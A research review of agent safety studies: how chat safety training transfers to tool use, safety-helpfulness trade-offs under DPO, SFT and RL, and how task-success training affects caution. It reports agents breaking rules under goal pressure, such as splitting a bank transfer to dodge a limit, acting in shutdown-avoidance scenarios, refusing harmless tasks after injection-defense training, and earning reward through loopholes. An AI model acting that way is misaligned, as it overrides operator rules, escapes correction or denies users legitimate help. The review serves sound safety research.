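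The ten models ended between 22% and 98% of their runs with the harmful tool, and eight of them did so in more than 65% of runs. An agent that picked tools at random would end half of its completed runs that way. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues designed the scenarios to create sharp conflicts and used settings meant to provoke violations.

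The rate fell from a baseline of 70.3% to 44.2% when the goal was implicit and to 57.6% when the prompt made the agent responsible for the outcome. It rose to 98.7% when the simulated environment gave only minor warnings about harmful actions. Some agents also failed to stop. In runs that lasted 10 to 15 rounds, between half and two-thirds of the actions were harmless assistance that did not resolve the conflict.

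Wang and colleagues attribute the violations to alignment training that makes models excessively helpful. Their experiments don't test this explanation, because they don't compare checkpoints from before and after helpfulness training. The models they tested also differ in size, pretraining data and later reinforcement learning. Violations were about as common in scenarios about avoiding shutdown (73%) as in those about serving a particular user (75%), so helpfulness toward the user probably doesn't fully explain them.

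## Does safety training reach an agent's actions, and what does it cost?

Safety training in chat carries over only partly to an agent's actions. Some models that refuse harmful requests in conversation carry them out once they have tools, and many act on risky but legitimate requests without checking first. Safety training on agent tasks makes models more careful, but it often makes them worse at ordinary tool use. Among models trained with DPO, the drop in performance on ordinary tasks ranges from almost none to near-total.

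### From chat to actions

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares how often models refuse requests for harmful information, taken from AdvBench, with how often they refuse the 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm, which require tools. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of the AdvBench requests but only 18% and 9% of the AgentHarm tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86% of the AgentHarm tasks, so giving a model tools doesn't always lead to low refusal rates. All three models are several generations old. The two benchmarks also contain different requests, which could account for part of the gap.

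*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how models respond to the same requests and rules with and without tools. The model worked for a simulated bank that prohibited transfers of more than $1,000. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that violated the rules. With tools, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them, although the rules also prohibited splitting a payment to get around the limit.

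Having to choose tools can weaken refusals too. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 375 harmful tasks in a simulated environment. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 70% of them when the researchers supplied the right tool for each step, but only 27% when it had to choose the tools itself. Supplying the tools may have made a task's purpose more obvious. But the models could recognize the harm in principle, because they almost always answered yes when asked beforehand whether a task might be harmful.

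Agents also break rules that keep them from reaching a goal. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026), for example, an agent might have to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, when every train arrives too late. GPT-4o satisfied 71% of the safety checks under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. It reached the goal 61% of the time under low pressure and 69% under high pressure, partly because reaching the goal by breaking a rule still counted as a success.

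An agent's safety can vary within a session. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven models a harmful request either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. All seven were safer after the ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B avoided the harmful action 6% of the time at the start and 58% after 20 tasks, although none of those tasks concerned safety. Completing ordinary tasks first had little effect on later tool use, changing the models' scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by between −4 and +5 points.

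These experiments put finished models in different situations, so they can't show which training stage failed to carry over. To find out, researchers have to train models themselves and measure the models' actions before and after training.

### Safety in ordinary requests

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO and ran its experiments on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks. In ToolEmu, one language model plays the agent and another makes up the results of its tool calls. A third model judges the finished trajectory, giving it separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The judge has a list of each task's possible risks and missing details, which the agent doesn't see.

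Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that become dangerous if the agent is careless, and few call for a refusal. In one, a user says a patient needs a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B first tried to change the record without reading it. After an error message, it looked up the current prescription of 1,000 milligrams, made up a new dose of 1,500 and entered it. The judge gave this trajectory 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

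Plaut lists the scores that different kinds of behavior typically receive:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Completes the task directly with only minor risks | 2 | 3 |
| Uses tools to find a safe approach, then acts | 3 | 3 |

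ToolEmu's original helpfulness score depended, in effect, on whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for judging helpfulness so that the helpfulness and safety scores would measure different things.

All 19 open-weight models tested, counting variants of the same model, scored poorly on safety, with averages from 0.9 to 1.8 across models and judges. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers had usually trained them to be safe in chat, but this didn't make them careful with tools. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored between 2.2 and 2.6 for safety and between 2.5 and 2.7 for helpfulness, which shows that an agent can do well on both.

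Plaut had expected helpfulness training to make safe agents unsafe. But the open models were already unsafe, so they first needed safety training.

### Training on safety and helpfulness in different orders

To create preference pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks, which produced 3,888 trajectories. Each pair had two trajectories for the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. One set of pairs favored the safer trajectory, another favored the more helpful one, and a third favored the one with the higher average of its safety and helpfulness scores.

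Plaut then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Plaut made five versions of each with DPO, training on safety alone, helpfulness alone, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, or the combined score. In two-stage training, the model from the first stage served as the reference model for the second.

Plaut drew the training pairs from half of the tasks, tested on the other half, and repeated the process with three different splits. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini acted as judges, and a model trained on one judge's scores was always tested by the other. This made it harder for a model to score well just by learning one judge's quirks.

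The table averages the test scores over the four models and both judges, with DPO's beta set to 0.05.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training raised the safety score by about one point, and later helpfulness training took back only 0.15 points. Plaut measures how much of the gain survives with a ratio called persistence:

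$$\text{Persistence of safety} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \to H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

$S$ stands for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S \to H$ for safety training followed by helpfulness training. The denominator is the difference in safety between a model trained only on safety and one trained only on helpfulness. A persistence of 1 means helpfulness training did not reduce the model's safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness. With the averages in the table, persistence is $(2.24 - 1.48)/(2.39 - 1.48)$, or 0.84.

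At a beta of 0.1, the average share of the safety gain that survived helpfulness training was also 84%, although individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. A value above 100% means that safety rose slightly after helpfulness training, possibly by chance. When safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived at a beta of 0.05 and 4% at 0.1, both close enough to zero to be noise.

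### Did safety persist, or was the second stage weak?

The 84% figure could mean that careful behavior is hard to train away. It could also mean that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo whatever the first stage had taught. The table gives some evidence for the second explanation. Helpfulness training on the original models barely changed their average helpfulness, which was 2.21 compared with 2.22. The score rose slightly in three models and fell in Llama 3.1 8B.

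The original models had limited room to improve, since they already scored above 2 out of 3. But the safety-trained models started at 1.48, and helpfulness training raised their score only to 1.62. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general but has not ruled it out. A test with a second training stage known to raise helpfulness substantially would help settle this.

DPO keeps a model close to a reference model, but this doesn't explain the result by itself. The reference was the original model in the first stage and the safety-trained model in the second, yet the first stage changed behavior far more. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behavior may overlap, so that a safety-trained model is already near a point where small changes no longer make it more helpful.

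The result also doesn't contradict earlier studies, including work on search agents, in which further training weakened a model's safety. Those studies measured whether models refuse harmful requests, whereas ToolEmu mostly measures whether they carry out legitimate ones carefully.

### The trade-off between safety and helpfulness

For each trained model, Plaut plotted the change in safety against the change in helpfulness. A downward-sloping line accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). In the table above, safety training raised safety by about one point and lowered helpfulness by about 0.7 points. An agent trained on both scores at once also fell near the line and was not good at both.

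The training data did not force this trade-off. Across its trajectories, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), and some trajectories scored highly on both. The better strategies are also simple, since an agent could look up the missing facts before acting. One possible reason the models didn't learn them is that the combined training had too few examples. It used about 2,100 pairs with one judge and 3,600 with the other, compared with more than 10,000 for safety or helpfulness alone. Plaut ran the combined training for three passes through the data instead of one, but repeated examples are less useful than new ones.

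Part of the measured loss in helpfulness comes from how ToolEmu works. A run ends when the agent replies to the user, so an agent that asks for the metformin dose never gets an answer. In real use, the doctor could supply the dose and the agent could finish the task. Unanswered questions can't explain the whole loss, though. Offering clear options typically earns 2 points for helpfulness, and the safety-trained models averaged only 1.48, so they must also have refused or failed at some tasks.

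The experiment covers one benchmark, one training algorithm and four fairly small models. Plaut used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Using four times as many added parameters gave similar results, with a persistence of 80% or 92% depending on beta and an $R^2$ of 0.75. Plaut did not have enough memory to train every parameter.

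A language model simulated the tools and generated the results of each action, so dangerous actions had no real consequences. The two judges were also language models, and one was stricter than the other. Before training, the four models' safety scores averaged about 1.6 with Qwen 3 32B as judge and 1.1 with GPT-5 mini. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces the influence of either one, but both could miss the same problems.

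### The cost of learning to refuse by imitation

ToolEmu's helpfulness score doesn't show whether a safer agent has become worse at using tools or only more reluctant to act. Tests that check the exact result of a task can detect losses of skill that a judge might miss.

Zhang and colleagues built AgentAlign, a training set of 18,749 examples, to teach agents to refuse harmful tasks while staying useful for harmless ones. They started from 240 short sequences of actions that a harmful task might involve, such as searching the web and then sending an email. A language model turned these sequences into harmful requests and harmless requests that use the same actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, while Mistral Large completed the harmless tasks. About 4,000 further examples came from existing tool-use datasets.

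The models learned from these examples through SFT, not from preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs its harmful tasks with 176 benign ones:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on benign tasks | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 69.1 → 63.3 | 0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 53.4 → 64.2 | 0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 45.9 → 53.5 | 0.6% → 12.5% |

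Two of the three models became better at benign tasks overall, perhaps because the training data included thousands of successful tool-use examples. They refused more of these tasks, but their improvement on the rest outweighed the added refusals.

Sun and colleagues found a much larger loss of tool-use ability when they trained Qwen3-4B on the same data. The model refused or avoided every harmful task on AgentHarm, compared with 61% before training. But its accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 64% to 17%, and its score on API-Bank, another tool-use test, fell from 85.6% to 64.8%. They report that the model had largely stopped making tool calls.

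They attribute the disagreement to the tests. AgentHarm's benign tasks closely resemble the training examples, because both are harmless versions of harmful tasks. A model can also earn partial credit on AgentHarm, for example by calling the right function in one step of several. BFCL's multi-turn tasks require a series of correct actions, and a program compares the final state of the simulated system with the correct one. A model that leaves out one necessary call fails the whole task.

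Partial credit can't be the full explanation, because the share of benign AgentHarm tasks completed perfectly rose from 16.5% to 36.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and stayed at 35.8% for Ministral. The starting model may also matter. Qwen3-4B was already good at using tools, so imitating Mistral Large could have replaced some of its methods with worse ones, while the older models had more room to improve. Sun and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the harmless examples alone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of copying another model's tool calls.

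### Rewards that check for rules

Reinforcement learning can reward safe behavior without any example replies or preference pairs. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, divided requests into three groups and wrote a rule for each:

- If the request is harmless, the agent should call a tool without asking for confirmation.
- If it is malicious, the agent should refuse and make no tool call.
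- If it is legitimate but risky, such as deleting a folder, the agent should ask for confirmation and then follow the answer.

The researchers trained the agents to ask for confirmation when a tool returned suspicious content. A simulated environment answered confirmation requests at random, so the agents had to learn to respect both "yes" and "no".

On the researchers' own tests, the 14-billion-parameter model handled 99% of malicious requests and 86% of risky ones correctly after training, up from 6% and 0%. Its score on an outside safety benchmark rose much less, from 31.9 to 43.5.

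Its results on ordinary tasks were also better on the researchers' own test:

| Model | BFCL | BFCL-Live | The researchers' utility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 95.3 → 91.3 | 75.2 → 54.7 | 56.0 → 92.5 |
| 14B | 95.5 → 67.3 | 74.8 → 42.2 | 75.0 → 94.6 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that safety training need not reduce usefulness, but both models lost more than 20 points on BFCL-Live, and the 14B model lost 28 on BFCL. The reward for harmless requests may explain the discrepancy. An agent could earn full reward by making a correctly formatted tool call without asking for confirmation, even if it chose the wrong function or arguments. BFCL checks whether the call is correct, while the researchers' own test measures whether an agent completes legitimate tasks without needless refusals or excessive caution.

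### Failures on the first step

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied models trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents and web pages that an agent reads. They tested how this training affects performance on 97 benign tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, giving each agent at most ten steps.

Of the study's two training methods, StruQ uses SFT with special markers that separate the user's instructions from other text, and SecAlign uses DPO. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign. The table shows how often each model produced a valid action on its first step and how often it completed the task.

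| Model | Defense training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ (SFT) | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign (DPO) | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign (DPO) | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ (SFT) | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign (DPO) | 53.6% | 1.0% |

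The agent's first action is the clearest test of competence because the agent has not yet read any outside text. The StruQ models usually failed by producing output that the software couldn't parse. The SecAlign models produced no malformed actions but refused to use a tool on almost half of the tasks, although the tasks were harmless.

An agent can recover from a bad first step, but only if it does something different when it retries. The Llama model trained with StruQ failed on its first step 77% of the time but completed 80% of the tasks, so it must usually have recovered on a later attempt. The Mistral model trained with SecAlign did better on the first step but completed only one of 97 tasks.

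Li and Zhao inserted suspicious phrases into about 30% of the tool results, so the completion rates partly measure how the agents react to those phrases. The completion and timeout rates add up to 100% for every model, which suggests that any run that ended within ten steps counted as completed, whether or not the agent did the task correctly.

Meta SecAlign scored within one point of the undefended model, though the comparison is inexact because it started from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. The same kind of preference training lowered the scores of the other two models by 23 and 50 points. Differences in the training data, the prompt format or the starting model must account for much of this range, so the results don't support a general claim that DPO makes agents incompetent.

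### Five training signals on the same model

AgentAlign used imitation, Sha and colleagues used rules, and SecAlign used preferences, but each study used its own models and tests. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on the same models and proposed a method that rewards safety and usefulness together.

RUBAS gives each training task a checklist of yes-or-no criteria in four areas: which tools the agent uses, what arguments it passes to them, whether its response is safe, and whether it helps the user. For a task that requires current information, one criterion might be that the agent calls the search tool. GPT-5.1 wrote the checklists. Programs check every criterion except whether a reply is a refusal, which requires a judge model.

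The share of criteria that the agent meets in each area, weighted by importance, gives a score $p$ between 0 and 1. RUBAS rescales it to $2p - 1$, so that failing every criterion earns −1 and meeting all of them earns 1. The reward for a trajectory is the weighted average of the four areas:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an agent refuses a legitimate request, so it meets all the safety criteria but fails on helpfulness. With equal weights on the four scores, its reward is $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, while a safe agent that also completes the task earns 1. A rule that rewards only the absence of harm would give both agents the same reward. RUBAS changes the weights according to whether a request is harmful, sensitive or benign.

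The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The risk score is an average over four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The BFCL score covers single-turn tasks only.

| Training | Signal | Risk | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| SFT | Imitation of safe trajectories | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| DPO | Preference for the trajectory with the higher RUBAS reward | 37.6 | 60.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Verdict of a safety classifier | 26.0 | 79.2 |
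| Reinforcement learning | Rules similar to those of Sha and colleagues | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| RUBAS | Checklist for safety and usefulness | 15.9 | 79.5 |

SFT and DPO each lowered BFCL scores by more than 20 points, while the three reinforcement learning methods lowered them by 3 to 5. RUBAS reduced risk the most, but it did not clearly preserve more skill than the simpler rewards. In Qwen3-14B, it did slightly better than the rules, with a risk of 24.8 compared with 26.4 and a BFCL score of 82.5 compared with 81.2.

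DPO's results were weak even though its preference pairs came from the same reward that worked well in reinforcement learning. For each task, Loye and colleagues sampled 12 trajectories from Qwen3-8B and paired the best with the worst. DPO may have done worse because it learned from this fixed collection and not from new attempts. The learning rate, which was the same for every method, may also have been too high for DPO.

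DPO did even worse on the other two models. Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash stopped making usable tool calls, and their BFCL scores fell to 0.2 and 0. Both models were trained on preference pairs containing trajectories from Qwen3-8B, not their own. GLM-4.7-Flash also broke down when trained with the rules or the safety classifier instead of DPO. RUBAS reduced GLM-4.7-Flash's risk from 37.1 to 28.2 and raised its BFCL score from 68.4 to 71.0.

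Loye and colleagues limited each training conversation to four turns, and their BFCL score leaves out the multi-turn tasks on which AgentAlign reduced performance. RUBAS could therefore reduce performance on long tasks more than these figures suggest.

### Learning when to continue and when to stop

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Their method, SCOPE, starts with SFT on three kinds of trajectories. In 2,199, an agent completes an ordinary task. In 460, it notices a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up, avoids it and still finishes the task. In the remaining 81, it refuses a harmful request or a task that no one could complete safely.

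After SFT, the agent goes through reinforcement learning that rewards only task success. No training stage uses preferences. Kang and colleagues measured ordinary skill with OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and safety with OS-BLIND, in which the user's instructions look harmless but following them can cause harm.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
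|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| SFT on all three kinds of trajectories | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Both scores rose together, unlike in Plaut's experiments. The comparison isn't direct, because SCOPE also taught the model to do ordinary tasks and could have offset a cost of safety training with new skill. To estimate that cost, Kang and colleagues trained versions of the model on different mixtures of trajectories for the same number of steps:

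| SFT data | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Most of the safety gain came from adding just 81 refusals to the training data of ordinary tasks and hazards. This raised the rate of avoided harm from 13.0% to 66.3% and lowered the OSWorld score by 3.5 points. Adding more refusals did not improve safety further and reduced ordinary skill, while adding examples of working around a hazard preserved that skill.

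OS-BLIND counts harm as avoided whether the agent finishes the task safely, refuses it or simply fails. Since the instructions look harmless, agents may have refused some tasks they could have completed safely. A score that counts only tasks completed without harm would distinguish agents that work safely from those that refuse or fail. Kang and colleagues applied that standard when selecting their hazard trajectories, but not in this test.

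## What does later training on task success add and undo?

Training on task success makes agents much better at long tasks, largely because they recover from errors more often. The gains shrink or disappear when an agent has only a few turns, and they mostly don't carry over to kinds of environments it didn't train in. This training can also weaken safe behavior that a model learned earlier, especially if the agent can earn rewards by cheating. Comparing a finished agent with an ordinary chat model therefore mixes these effects with those of preference training.

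### Attempts and turns

Pass@k counts attempts but ignores how long each attempt may last. Pass@(K,T) adds that limit. It is the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most $T$ turns:

$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = P\big(\text{at least one of } \tau^{(1)}, \dots, \tau^{(K)} \text{ succeeds within } T \text{ turns}\big)$$

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare Qwen3 models before and after RL on task success. The table shows how GRPO training changed the 8-billion-parameter model's scores with eight attempts per task.

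| Task | Full turn limit | With 25% of the turns | With 50% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (grid puzzle) | 70 | 34.0 → 31.9 | 49.5 → 58.8 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 10 | 42.8 → 31.5 | 51.6 → 54.5 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 24 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 23.2 → 27.5 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 10 | 29.8 → 27.0 | 34.9 → 40.5 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

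Training raised scores by 7 to 20 points when agents had all their turns. When they had only a quarter of the turns, all four scores fell, including an 11-point drop in programming. In the 4-billion-parameter model, three of the four scores fell at the tightest limit and the fourth stayed the same. Because a tight limit makes some tasks impossible for any agent, Zhu and colleagues calculated the best achievable scores. They found that the trained models had no clear advantage even where much higher scores were possible.

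With enough turns, the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Reinforcement learning apparently extended the range of problems the models could solve in these multi-turn tasks, although earlier studies of single-turn tasks had found that it did not.

### Recovering from errors

To find out whether training improves individual decisions, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the 4B model in the same situations and drew 16 actions from each. In FrozenLake, they calculated exactly how good each action was, assuming the agent played optimally afterwards. In programming, they ran the code from each step against the tests.

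The trained model chose better in only 43% of the FrozenLake situations and 47% of the programming ones. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the decision, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases on both tasks. After these errors, it completed 51% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 39% for the original model, and 39% of programming tasks, compared with 23%.

A hypothetical example shows how this can lower the success rate under tight turn limits and raise it under loose ones. Suppose an agent completes a task on its first turn 60% of the time and, if it fails, has a 20% chance of fixing the error on each later turn. Training changes both probabilities to 50%. With one turn, the original agent succeeds more often than the trained agent (60% against 50%). The trained agent succeeds more often with two turns (75% against 68%) and with four (94% against 80%).

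Training might make this trade because the reward depends only on the final result, so an agent loses nothing by making a mistake and correcting it within the limit. During the programming training, the average reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. This trade is bad for an agent that makes purchases or deletes records, because it may not be able to undo a mistake.

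Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models assign to actions in Terminal-Bench. The original model gave the trained model's individual actions nearly as much probability as its own. But the trained model's log probability for a whole successful trajectory was about 228 nats higher than the original's. Small shifts add up over steps, as they do in preference training, but here they led toward success. The trajectory figure, unlike the action figure, includes the agent's written reasoning, so part of the gap may come from changes in how the model reasons.

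The loss at tight turn limits is avoidable. With BudgetMix, the researchers randomly set the limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum during training and told the agent how many turns remained. The 8B model's programming score with a quarter of the turns rose from 31.5 to 45.5, slightly above the original model's 42.8, and its score with all the turns stayed about the same. Rewarding good individual steps also helped in FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate each step's value. On BFCL, where they had no such calculation, methods that estimate each step's contribution did no better at tight limits.

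### Handing over a task midway

An agent's early actions determine the situations it faces later, so a high final score could mean that it reaches good situations, that it acts well in them, or both. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) separates the two with checkpoint handoff, in which one checkpoint takes over a task from another.

In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the handoff works as follows:

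1. One checkpoint, the "reacher", starts the task and has up to 48 actions.
2. After each action, software checks whether the task is now exactly two valid actions from success. The handoff happens at the first such state.
3. The software restores two copies of that state, with the same history and the same two actions left.
4. An SFT checkpoint continues from one copy and an RL checkpoint from the other. Each is called a "solver".

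If the reacher never gets within two actions of success, the attempt counts as a failure for both solvers.

Liu and Qian ran SFT and RL checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, with four runs per task. The SFT checkpoint got within two actions of success in 13.3% of runs and the RL checkpoint in 82.5%. From identical states, the SFT solver finished 56.5% of the tasks and the RL solver 95.7%. In one of these states, the agent was holding a pencil that it had to put on a shelf. The SFT solver first looked around, while the RL solver walked to the shelf and put the pencil down.

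The next table gives the success rate for each combination.

| Reacher | SFT solver | RL solver |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| RL | 48.3% | 79.2% |

Each entry is the share of runs that reached a handoff multiplied by the share the solver then completed. Switching to the RL solver adds 31 points after an RL start but only 7 after an SFT start, because few runs that start with SFT get close enough to finish. The pattern was similar in TravelPlanner, where an agent collects travel information and then writes a plan. At three model sizes, the RL solver's advantage was two to three times as large when an RL-trained model had also collected the information.

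Differences in the starting models probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Zhu and colleagues. RL greatly improved the solver's decisions even when it had two actions left and no room for mistakes. But Liu and Qian's SFT checkpoint could hardly do the task and usually failed by repeating actions that changed nothing, whereas Zhu and colleagues started from models that already solved about half of the puzzles and programming tasks when given eight attempts. Training can fix many poor decisions in a weak agent, while the remaining gains in a better one may come mostly from recovery.

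Neither study compared checkpoints from before and after preference training. Researchers could use the same handoff to make that comparison, which would show whether preference training changes the situations an agent gets into or what it does once there.

### How far the gains carry over

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models in one environment and tested them in others. The table shows the change in the 7B model's score, in points.

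| Training environment | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Gains in other environments were small, and some scores fell sharply. After training in BabyAI, the model's shopping score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues found that transfer was sensitive to differences in the knowledge the environments require, the form of their observations and the actions they allow. Within one environment, skills carried over well between easy and hard tasks.

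Training on task success can also make an agent more concise. When the 3B model was trained on easy BabyAI tasks, its average number of turns fell from 10.8 to 4.2 and its average trajectory from 625 to 161 tokens. RLHF also shortened the reasoning of the Nemotron-Cascade models, so shorter trajectories in a finished agent could come from either preference training or training on task success.

### Imitation after reinforcement learning

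A later round of imitation can contribute more to an agent's skill than reinforcement learning does. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, tracks the behavior of an open 375-billion-parameter model through its training. The developers used reinforcement learning to train five experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, science and instruction following. They then merged the experts' parameters into one model and finished with SFT on demonstrations. This sequence has no preference stage.

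Checkpoints were tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which the agent types commands into a live terminal. An "interrupt loop" is a run of at least five turns in which the agent keeps trying to interrupt or quit whatever is running.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Badly formatted responses per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

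Reinforcement learning did not make loops much rarer, but it changed what the agent did in them. The share of turns inside loops that exactly repeated the previous turn's commands fell from 62% to 0.3%. The agent had learned to vary its commands, but it often still failed to wait for the terminal to respond. The SFT examples taught it to wait. In those examples, the agent waited in 70% of the turns that followed unchanged output, compared with none of 446 such turns in similar data from before reinforcement learning.

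SFT raised the pass rate by 24 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 8, but the comparison favors SFT because its data included sessions in the same terminal software as the benchmark. The reinforcement learning included no terminal tasks, so its 8-point gain came entirely from training on other kinds of task. This fits the small but mostly positive transfer that Xi and colleagues measured. The lack of terminal tasks may also explain why reinforcement learning did not remove the loops here, even though the trained agent in ALFWorld had largely stopped looping.

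The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made small models prone to repetitive loops. To correct this in two of the small models in the same family, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, the team added a brief stage of preference training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using pairs drawn from the models' own looping outputs. Anyone who compared only the first and last checkpoints might credit agent training with the fix, or blame preference training for any loops that remained.

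### Lost caution in search agents

Training on task success can weaken safe behavior even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer factual questions with a search engine, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting.

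On ordinary harmful requests, the trained models refused about as often as before, with refusal scores of 92.5% against 91.8% for Qwen and 97.1% against 96.2% for Llama. The Qwen model often turned such a request into a harmless search. When asked about laundering money, for example, it looked up the legal consequences. Many of the Llama model's searches were harmful even though it refused in its answers, and its high refusal score did not reflect this.

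In stress tests, the safety of the search queries fell by up to 68.6% in the Qwen models and 69.6% in the Llama models, relative to the instruction-tuned versions. The trained models also ran several harmful searches in a row, while the instruction-tuned models more often turned to safer topics. Refusal fell by up to 24%, and the safety of the answers by up to 32%. These declines appeared in both model families and with both PPO and GRPO, and were usually larger with GRPO.

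As training progressed, accuracy on factual questions rose while the safety of searches in the stress tests fell. The researchers trace this decline in safety to a conflict between two goals. The reward favors queries that closely match the question because they tend to find the right answer, but when a request is harmful, it is safer to search for something else.

The repair adds a penalty to the reward:

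$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\; h \cdot d)$$

Here $h$ is a list of internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text), taken from a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model at the point where a search begins. The direction $d$ separates harmful searches from harmless ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A search whose activations point toward the harmful side gets a lower reward.

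This penalty restored the safety of searches to the level of the instruction-tuned models within 200 training steps, with little effect on accuracy. It worked even when all the training questions were harmless, because about a tenth of ordinary queries fell slightly on the harmful side and were therefore penalized. Penalizing a random direction had no effect. When Yang and colleagues trained only on harmful examples and gave no reward for correct answers, the model stopped searching or sent a meaningless placeholder as its query.

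They measured the repair with the same kind of stress test that had revealed the problem, so the repair might fail against attempts to get around the penalty. A language model rated the safety of the searches, though its ratings were within one point of people's on a five-point scale in 90% of a sample.

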